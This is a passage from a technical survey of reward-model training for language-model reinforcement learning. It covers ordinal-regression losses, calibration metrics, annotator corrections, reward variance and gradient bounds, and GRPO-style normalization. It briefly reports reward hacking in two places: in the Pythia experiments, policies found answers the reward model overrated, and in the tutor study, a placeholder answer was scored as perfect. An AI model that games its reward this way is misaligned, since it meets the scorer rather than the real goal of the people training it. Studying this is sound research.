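Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticize the margin, scaled and soft-label losses because they don't model how annotators choose a strength label. The developer therefore has to guess the values of m or p, and guess again for a dataset with different categories. They instead use ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories, which learns thresholds along the range of possible margins together with the scores. The probability that an annotator's label lies above a threshold ζ is σ(d − ζ).

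Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds when B is preferred. For a pair with a margin of 1, the model predicts that 24% of annotators find A slightly better, 26% better and 12% much better, while 20% see no clear difference and 18% prefer B. Training maximizes the probability of the labels annotators gave. It can reveal, for example, that annotators reserve "much better" for very large differences.

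Graded labels alone don't stop margins from growing. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair already falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same constant above 1 always lowers the loss. They observed this growth in experiments and added a penalty on the squared thresholds to stop it. The penalty makes the scale finite, but the developer again has to choose its weight.

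They trained reward models on two datasets, from three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. The main version of ordinal regression had the best average accuracy in 7 of the 12 combinations. Its clearest win was on RewardBench with Llama 3.1 trained on HelpSteer2, where it scored 84.3%, compared with 80.2% for the margin loss, 75.7% for the scaled loss and 72.2% for soft labels. With Mistral, the scaled loss was ahead on RewardBench for both datasets. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in 7 combinations and trailed it in 5, so the advantage that Wang and colleagues found may not hold in other settings.

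Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the margins by which reward models ranked pairs incorrectly on RewardBench. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors, with an average margin of 3.83 and some as large as 20. A margin of 3.83 implies 98% confidence in the wrong answer. Ordinal regression made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.50 and none above 2.5. Making fewer errors is a real improvement in ranking, but the smaller margins are harder to interpret, because dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error margin just as much without correcting any rankings.

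A test on strength labels gives better evidence about the margins because it adjusts for scale. On 448 held-out pairs, ordinal regression predicted the exact label for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. The researchers also fitted thresholds to the finished reward models from the other three losses. Their highest scores were 16.1% for the exact label and 48.7% for coming within one level. Training on the order of the strength categories therefore improved the relative sizes of the margins, which fitting thresholds afterwards could not do.

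### Measuring calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its implied probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all pairs for which it predicts an 80% preference, annotators should choose the favored answer about 80% of the time. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and takes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

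where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Lower is better. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is again better.

Three reward models can each rank 70% of pairs correctly but predict different probabilities that the higher-scored response is better. The first predicts 95% for every pair, and the second predicts 70% for every pair. The third predicts 90% for half the pairs and ranks 90% of those correctly, and it predicts just over 50% for the other half and ranks 50% of those correctly.

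| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all pairs | 70% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 70% for all pairs | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for half, 50% for half | 70% | 0 | 0.17 |

Dividing the first model's scores by about 3.5 reduces its margins from 2.94 to 0.85 and turns it into the second model. No such division turns the second model into the third, whose margins distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. Only the Brier score improves when margins make this distinction. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses the Brier score for its main comparisons for this reason, noting that a model that always predicts the average rate can have an ECE of zero.

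After training, developers can correct an overall error of scale with Platt scaling, which replaces the raw margin d with σ(a · d + b) and fits a and b on a few labeled examples. Peng and colleagues applied it to their reward model trained on chatbot conversations, fitting a and b on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half. They found that pairs with larger margins were more often ranked correctly. This result shows that the margins contain information about confidence, but not that the raw scores had the right scale, since the fit would have corrected a wrong one.

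A bounded score doesn't guarantee calibration either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of ratings. The probability that A beats B is then the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, the average ratings of two answers can differ by at most 9. But training on preferences alone still pushes preferred answers toward the top rating and rejected answers toward the bottom one. To counter this, the method labels answers as good, normal or bad and steers each one into the matching part of the scale. The reported gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models are in benchmark accuracy rather than calibration.

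### Calibration of published reward models

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, in which a reward model has to find the best of four answers. They turned the scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

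Models with a low calibration error also tended to rank high on the benchmark's leaderboard. The correlation was strongest in Focus, which tests for off-topic answers, and Safety, and weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in Focus and Safety, whereas in mathematics one small slip can ruin an otherwise good answer, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

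Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. If a reward model gives nearly 100% to its top answer every time, its calibration error rises and falls with its error rate. Calibration error also depends on the scale of the scores. In the earlier example, model L gives answer A a probability of 67% and model S gives it 37%. Both models choose A every time, but if A is always the best answer, L appears much better calibrated. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of miscalibration on reinforcement learning to future work.

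### Differences between annotators

Even a well-fitted reward model gives one score per answer, while annotators use rating scales in different ways. Some spread their ratings over the whole scale from 0 to 100 and others stay within a narrow band. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training by modeling annotator j's rating of an answer as

rating = α_j · r(x, y) + β_j + noise

The slope α_j converts the reward model's units into annotator j's, and β_j is that annotator's baseline. Fitting an ordinary regression for each annotator would be unreliable because some gave only six ratings. Raj instead takes a weighted average of each annotator's own estimated slope and the population average. The weight on the annotator's own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of true slopes between annotators and V is the uncertainty of this annotator's estimate. When an annotator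 gave few ratings, V is large and the result stays close to the population average. Raj estimates β_j the same way.

As long as the slope is positive, this correction can't change how a reward model ranks two answers for the same annotator. On PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries, pairwise accuracy was 68.34% with and without it. But the correction reduced the typical error in predicting the ratings of 1,394 annotators by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3, and the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%.

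Correcting the baselines alone reduced the error in predicting ratings by 7.46%, and adding the slopes contributed about one more percentage point. Raj attributes the lower Bradley-Terry loss to a minority of annotators with unusual baselines. This is puzzling, because a baseline cancels when the same person rates both answers, so only the slope correction can change the margin.

Raj also used the correction in reinforcement learning, training a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Performance collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0 with uncorrected rewards, but not with corrected ones, and a separate judge scored the answers from the policy trained on corrected rewards 2.16 points higher. Better calibration may have caused the improvement, but multiplying rewards by new slopes also changes their size relative to the KL penalty, which by itself affects the final policy.

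The method did worse than the population average when it had about three ratings per annotator, and Raj recommends using it only with five or more. It also failed badly on some reward models. In a test that treated five quality criteria as if they were annotators, it reduced the error by 42% for a reward model built on Phi-3 but increased it by 171% for one built on Llama 3.

### Does better calibration train a better policy?

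Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this more directly, on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Their judge, built by their company FuturixAI, is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an additional output layer. It reads a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect" and calibrated it with Platt scaling, fitted on 1,024 solutions written by other models. The comparison judge used the same underlying language model, prompt and calibration procedure, but took its probability from the model's next-token prediction.

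Each judge supplied the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The training used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward differences affected the updates. The calibration columns cover the 25,600 solutions the policy wrote during each run, and the last column gives accuracy on 500 held-out problems.

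| Reward | ECE | Brier score | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Next-token judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Checking against the reference answer | – | – | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge halved the ECE, but the two trained policies differed by only 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1), too little to separate from noise with a single run of each. Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that in 57% of the groups, the policy's eight solutions were either all correct or all wrong, and a better judge can barely improve training in such groups.

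The group-mean baseline offers a further explanation. On average, the next-token judge's rewards were 0.09 to 0.13 below the true rate of correct answers, and the calibrated judge's were 0.04 to 0.06 below. Undervaluing all the solutions in a group equally raises a judge's ECE, but subtracting the group mean removes that error before the update. The calibrated judge was also better at ranking, so even a clear difference between the policies would not have shown that calibration was the cause. When only one of the eight solutions was correct, the calibrated judge gave that solution the highest score 59% of the time, against 52% for the next-token judge.

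Agnihotri and Kapoor also evaluated a conventional reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. When they applied the function σ directly to its score for a single answer, the average prediction was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. A gap like this is expected because a single score has an arbitrary offset. After calibration on 100 labels, the conventional model was still worse than their judge at predicting whether a single answer was correct, with a Brier score of 0.217 against 0.184. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, the conventional model did better than the judge, with 0.079 against 0.160.

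Calibration can also fail when the problems change. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy usually got wrong. The judge assigned solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The reward also included partial credit for the steps before the first mistake. Correct solutions received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a difference of 0.32, whereas checking against the reference answer gives a difference of 1. After 25 training steps the policy had barely improved, at 72.3%, while a policy trained with the reference answers had reached 75.0%. After 50 steps the scores were 74.1% and 75.3%. The judge's ranking errors probably contributed to the slow start, but a reward difference about a third as large also makes the updates smaller.

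## How reward variance sets the speed of learning

When a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers a policy samples, every advantage is small and the policy barely changes. Reward variance measures how far apart those scores lie. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

Var(x) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

where the expectation is over the answers y that π samples, and r̄(x) is their average score. It is also half the mean squared margin between two independently sampled answers:

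Var(x) = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

This follows from writing the margin as (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) − (r(x, y′) − r̄(x)) and squaring it. Each of the two squared terms averages Var(x), and the cross term averages zero because the samples are independent.

In the example with three answers, the policy samples A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table lists the squared margin for each pair of samples.

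| Two samples | Probability | Model L | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.12 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.01 | 3.61 |
| The same answer twice | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward variance (half the average) | | 0.61 | 0.0061 | 0.94 |

The three models are equally accurate, but their reward variances differ by a factor of up to 150. Variance grows with the square of the reward scale, so S's variance is a hundredth of L's. T has the highest variance because it gives clearly different rewards to B and C, which the policy samples often.

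Reward variance also depends on the policy. If the policy sampled A and B with probability 0.01 each and C otherwise, model L's reward variance would fall from 0.61 to 0.05 without any change to its scores.

### Why low variance means a small gradient

A language model turns its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. Suppose for simplicity that each whole answer y has its own logit. The derivative of the expected score with respect to that logit is then

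π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x))

An answer's logit changes quickly only if the policy samples the answer often and its score is far from the average.

| Derivative for | Model L | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.026 | 0.206 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.279 |
| C | −0.35 | −0.035 | −0.485 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.70 | 0.070 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.78 | 0.078 | 0.97 |

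The sum of absolute values is the average distance of a score from the mean, which cannot exceed the standard deviation. The standard deviation, the square root of the reward variance, therefore limits the size of the whole gradient.

Real language models choose one token at a time, and all answers share the same parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar limit for them. If scores lie between −1 and 1, then

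size of gradient ≤ 6 · n · J · Var(x)^(1/3)

where n is the number of tokens in an answer and J is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits. The proof separates answers whose scores are within some distance c of the average from the rest.

- Softmax can raise the probability of one token only by lowering that of others, so the gradient depends on differences in expected score between tokens. Among answers within c of the average, these differences are at most 2c, and the answers contribute at most 2 · n · J · c.
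- By Chebyshev's inequality, the policy samples the remaining answers with a total probability of at most Var(x) / c². They contribute at most 4 · n · J · Var(x) / c².

Setting c to Var(x)^(1/3) makes the two limits add up to the formula above.

The limit doesn't depend on the average score, so if all of a policy's samples are equally bad, the gradient is as small as if they were all equally good. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, doesn't have this problem, because its gradient raises the probability of the given answer even if the policy would almost never sample it. PPO has the problem because its gradient at the start of each iteration is the same as the ordinary policy gradient, and the two stay close as long as the policy moves little within the iteration.

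Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets with the language models GPT-2 and T5. Three datasets contained many prompts on which the starting policy's samples had nearly identical scores and a poor average. Reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to these prompts.

These experiments used Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If all scores shrink by a factor of ten, Adam restores most of the lost step size, so without a KL penalty L and S would train the policy at similar speeds. But Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch. If a batch contains one prompt with margins like L's and another with margins like S's, the second contributes about a tenth as much to the gradient as the first, and Adam's rescaling doesn't change that proportion.

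Raising the learning rate, changing the softmax temperature and rewarding the policy for more varied answers didn't solve the problem either. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked better, because it moved the policy toward answers with more varied scores. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

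Training on a reward model with higher variance can even raise the true reward faster at first than training on the true reward itself. Suppose L's scores are the true reward. In the simplified setting with one logit per answer, the initial rate at which the expected true reward rises is the sum of the products of L's derivatives and those of the model used for training. This rate is 0.198 when training on L, 0.020 on S and 0.248 on T. T starts 25% faster than the true reward because it moves probability away from C more quickly. This advantage can't last, since T hardly distinguishes A from B.

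### From the gradient to training time

In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance grows slowly, at a rate of at most a constant times the variance to the power 4/3. This rules out the possibility that a small initial gradient grows rapidly after a few steps and makes training fast. They then derived three theorems about t(γ), the training time until the expected reward for a prompt has risen by γ.

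The first theorem gives a minimum time. If v is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, then

t(γ) ≥ K · v^(−1/3)

where K = min(1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))) / (8n²J²), J is its largest value up to that time, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the second term in the minimum is 1. Dividing the variance by 100 raises the minimum time by a factor of 4.6. The theorem applies to any measure of reward, so low variance in the reward model's scores also delays improvement in the ground truth reward. High variance permits fast learning but doesn't guarantee it, and the theorem doesn't imply that what the policy learns is good. In principle, J could also grow enough during training to offset low variance.

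The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. For any such policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes t(γ) for the ground truth reward as long as one likes. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2 / |Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible answers, for which

t(γ) = O(1 / π₀(y* | x))

Here y* is an answer whose true reward exceeds the policy's starting average by more than γ. The formula means the time is at most a constant divided by the initial probability of y*.

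The accurate but slow model puts all answers in the correct order but keeps their scores within an interval of width 1/T, where T is large. The variance is then at most 1/T², and learning time grows at least in proportion to T. The inaccurate but fast model gives y* a score of 1 and every other answer a score near zero, and it may rank the others in reverse order. In the three-answer example, it could score A at 1, C at 0.1 and B at 0. That ranks two of the three pairs correctly, but with 1,000 possible answers the same construction would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly.

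The inaccurate model succeeds because it identifies one good answer that the policy already samples sometimes. High accuracy does no harm in itself. The full version of the theorem shows that training can be fast or slow at almost any level of accuracy.

The third theorem shows that which reward model produces faster learning depends on the starting policy, so no ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can be right for all policies. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are both good answers. One reward model scores y₁ at 1 and everything else at −1, and the other does the same for y₂. If the policy samples the answer scored at 1 with probability p, the reward variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0.84 at p = 0.3 and 0.0004 at p = 0.0001. A policy that often samples y₁ and almost never samples y₂ therefore learns quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy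 that often samples y₂ and almost never samples y₁. This holds even when both policies start with the same expected true reward.

All three theorems assume that scores lie between −1 and 1, that training follows the exact gradient instead of an estimate from samples, and that the steps are infinitely small (gradient flow). The first covers any language model that writes one token at a time and picks tokens with softmax. The second and third assume a tabular policy, in which every answer to every prompt has its own logit, so learning that one answer is good doesn't make similar answers more likely. The upper limits on time also require a small enough KL penalty.

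### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the ground truth reward. They trained reward models on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback and trained the policy with RLOO on about 8,000 others.

Five reward models were trained on different mixes of answer pairs to give them different reward variances. For 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, both answers came from the starting policy (on-policy pairs). The other prompts kept their original UltraFeedback answers, written by other language models (off-policy pairs). ArmoRM labeled all the pairs. A sixth, untrained reward model used the true reward but multiplied the scores for half of the prompts by 0.001, which does not change how answers to the same prompt rank.

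| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, half of the prompts scaled down | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The scaled-down model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Training on the true reward was also slower at first than training on the best imperfect model. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.507 with off-policy accuracy, and 0.940 with the average of the two.

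These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be perfectly accurate but produce slow learning. Among the five trained models, reward variance and on-policy accuracy rise together almost exactly (the correlation is 0.999 for the values in the table), so their results can't show whether the policy learned faster because variance was higher or because the reward model ranked the policy's own answers more accurately. Only the constructed model separates these two explanations. It shows that learning can be slow with an accurate reward model, but not that ordinary training produces such models.

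The correlations also describe the beginning of training. An epoch covers half of the training prompts, and the full runs lasted six epochs. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. This resulted from reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. Models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were especially prone to it. Reward variance helped the policy change quickly, but how long those changes kept improving the true reward depended on the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given level of true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

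Before training, Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 answers, 10 for each of 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, so the values in the table are roughly the share of variance within prompts. For the true reward, about 74% of the variance was between prompts, compared with 37% for the model trained only on on-policy pairs.

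As in batch normalization, differences between prompts inflate this standard deviation and so shrink the margins within each prompt. The five trained models were also trained with a small version of Eisenstein and colleagues' centering penalty, which discourages such differences. Part of their early lead over the true reward may therefore come from the choice of scale.

Four repeats with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, gave weaker results. The table shows correlations after one epoch.

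| Experiment | Variance and gain in the training reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Average of variance and accuracy, and gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

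Reward variance predicted the gain in the reward used for training fairly well in every experiment. It was a much weaker predictor of the gain in true reward, which is what matters to developers. The third experiment had the weakest correlations, probably because its five trained models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76. Averaging variance with accuracy improved the predictions in every case, though the two have different units and the equal weights are arbitrary.

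Multiplying all scores by a constant raises the variance but doesn't reliably speed up learning. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, it didn't change the trends. They point out that when the expected gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, which multiplication enlarges too. The Adam optimizer would also cancel most of the scaling. Razin and colleagues suggest sampling more answers per prompt to improve the estimate, or encouraging larger margins when training the reward model.

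### Published reward models

The second set of experiments used four published reward models and six starting policies, and is closer to the choice developers face. The table shows the gain in true reward after two epochs of RLOO, averaged over three runs. The first row gives each reward model's RewardBench score.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
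|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of on-policy pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other models. It never produced the largest gain in true reward and produced the smallest for four of the six policies.

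The best reward model depended on the policy, as the third theorem predicts. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B, despite its modest RewardBench score. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four reward models but the highest average gain, narrowly ahead of RM-Tulu-V2-8B. Still, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had both the highest benchmark score and the largest average gain for four policies, so a developer who relied on RewardBench would have done reasonably well. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the differences between the four reward models were too small to distinguish from noise.

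The Instruct policies, which their developer had already trained to follow instructions, had lower reward variance than the others under every reward model (0.25 to 0.34, compared with 0.40 to 0.64). Most of their gains were also smaller. Low variance may have slowed their learning, but they may also have had less room to improve.

### Choosing and adapting prompts

Developers can also raise reward variance by changing which prompts they train on. In the simplest case, a program scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. Several methods therefore discard very easy and very hard problems, or sample problems in proportion to their reward variance.

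*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to open-ended instructions, where a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria. The judge also compares two of the policy's answers to each prompt. If they are equally good, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the list. More prompts need this as the policy becomes more capable. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, 8% of prompts needed it for a 0.6-billion-parameter policy and 41% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

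They also tested using reward variance to decide when to change a prompt. This version added a requirement to the prompt when the standard deviation of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell below 3. The table shows the average result on three instruction-following benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

| Prompts that receive a new requirement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.02 |
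| All | 42.13 |
| Those with low reward variance | 42.54 |
| A random 28% | 42.82 |
| Those with two equally good answers, according to the judge | 43.19 |

Selecting by reward variance did worse than selecting at random. The differences are small, and the reported error bars cover only repeated evaluations, not repeated training. But the result fits a weakness of reward variance, which counts every difference in score, even between equally good answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, can magnify such differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

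New variance isn't always useful either. One prompt in the study asked for a friendly email to an employee that mentioned the company's rule on doctor's notes. All the sampled answers scored 100. After the judge added a request for the policy's specific name, the average fell to 92.5 and the standard deviation rose from 0 to 14.9. An answer with the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" scored 100, while one that told the employee to consult a supervisor scored 60. The change restored the learning signal, but it rewarded using a placeholder for the missing name.

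Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate useful variance from noise in a related problem. They train a language model to write system prompts, the standing instructions that a second, fixed model receives before each question. The reward for a system prompt is the share of questions that the fixed model then answers correctly. Suppose the policy writes N system prompts, each with its own true success rate pᵢ on one question, and the fixed model answers the question M times under each. The expected variance of the measured rewards is

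(N − 1)/N² · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average success rate. The first term is noise from sampling a limited number of answers, and the second reflects real differences between system prompts. If 16 system prompts all had a success rate of 50% and the fixed model answered once under each, the expected variance would be 0.23, although none of the system prompts is better than another. More answers reduce the first term but not the second.

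When Gao and colleagues trained separately on each of 10 questions from the mathematics competition AIME, the improvement rose roughly linearly with the reward variance due to real differences between system prompts. But training on all 30 questions from the 2024 competition at once produced no improvement. Different questions favored different system prompts, so the prompts' average scores were about the same. Training on the full set did work for a dataset of precise formatting instructions, where a good system prompt helps with most questions.

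The method estimates the noise, subtracts it from the measured variance, and keeps the few questions with the largest remainder, two by default. A system prompt trained on two AIME questions also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks and for a larger model. The formula doesn't transfer directly to a reward model that gives an answer the same score every time, because repeated scoring adds no noise. But such a model's errors still add to its reward variance, and rescoring the answers can't reveal them.

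## What reward normalization removes and what it distorts

Many algorithms divide scores or advantages by a standard deviation before they update the policy. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so a constant that multiplies all scores cancels out. The relative sizes of margins can still matter, though, and much depends on which standard deviation the algorithm uses.

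| Method | Advantage of answer y to prompt x | Scores behind the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Running reward scaling, common in PPO | r(x, y) / s_run − V(x) | All scores since training began |
| Batch-wide normalization | (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) / s_batch | All answers in the current batch |
| GRPO | (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) / s(x) | The sampled answers to prompt x |

Here r̄(x) is the mean score of the prompt's sampled answers, and V(x) is the value function's prediction of the scaled score, simplified to one prediction per prompt. Implementations add a small constant, such as 0.0001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

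The next table applies GRPO's formula to models L, S and T, using the exact mean and standard deviation under the policy instead of estimates from samples.

| Answer | Model L | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.06 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| C (worst) | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

L and S now train the policy identically, but T still scores B almost as high as A. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number can't change the ratio of two margins. Both before and after normalization, the margin between A and B is half the margin between A and C under L, and a twentieth of it under T.

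The relative margins also disappear if the algorithm samples only two answers per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference. Under all three models, A and B get advantages of 1 and −1 when they are sampled together, and averaging over every possible second sample gives A an advantage of 0.8, B 0.3 and C −0.5. Order alone determines the update here, as Sun and colleagues' argument requires. With three or more samples, the relative margins affect the update again.

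Batch-wide and running normalization remove less of the difference in reward scale between prompts than GRPO's division does. Suppose a batch contains one prompt with L's scores and another with S's. After subtracting each prompt's mean, the standard deviation over the batch is about 0.56. The best answer has an advantage of 2.34 for the first prompt and 0.23 for the second, so the tenfold difference remains. GRPO gives the best answer 1.66 in both cases. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training language models to make recommendations, states the general rule that under batch-wide scaling, the sum of a prompt's squared advantages is proportional to its share of the reward variance. Under GRPO's scaling, that sum is the same for every prompt whose scores differ at all.

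GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can therefore undo the slow learning that Razin and colleagues proved for low reward variance, since their theorems assume an algorithm without this step. For their accurate reward model that causes slow learning, the division would stretch the tiny margins back to a normal size, but this works only if those margins are correct.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

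The effect of the division is easiest to calculate when a program scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026) compare GRPO with two popular variants in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") omits the division. DAPO keeps it, but discards every group whose answers all received the same reward and samples other prompts as replacements. Both variants also change other details, which the comparison leaves out.

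Suppose k of G answers are correct. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of (1 − k/G) / s and each wrong one −(k/G) / s. Let u₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the correct answers and u₋ the average over the wrong ones. Correct answers make up a share k/G of the group, so the group's average update is

(k/G) · (1 − k/G) / s · (u₊ − u₋) = s · (u₊ − u₋)

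The last step holds because (k/G) · (1 − k/G) equals s². The update moves the policy from wrong answers toward correct ones, with a coefficient equal to the standard deviation s. Without division by s, the coefficient would be s². The table lists both coefficients for groups of eight.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | Discarded |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
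| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When one answer out of eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives them 0.875 and −0.125. Both algorithms give the most weight to an evenly split group, but a group with one correct answer gets 66% of that maximum under GRPO and only 44% under Dr. GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shifts weight from problems of medium difficulty to very hard and very easy ones.

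This shift changes what training maximizes. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO, with many samples per prompt, instead follows the gradient of

2 · arcsin(√p)

Raising a success rate from 5% to 6% increases this function about 2.2 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. So does raising it from 94% to 95%, which is harder to justify because the policy has little left to learn from a problem it nearly always solves. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective to the plain success rate. Both objectives have the same optimum if the policy can learn to solve every problem, so the choice matters only for the path of training, or when improving on one problem makes the policy worse at another. A larger constant in the denominator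 brings GRPO's objective closer to the plain success rate.

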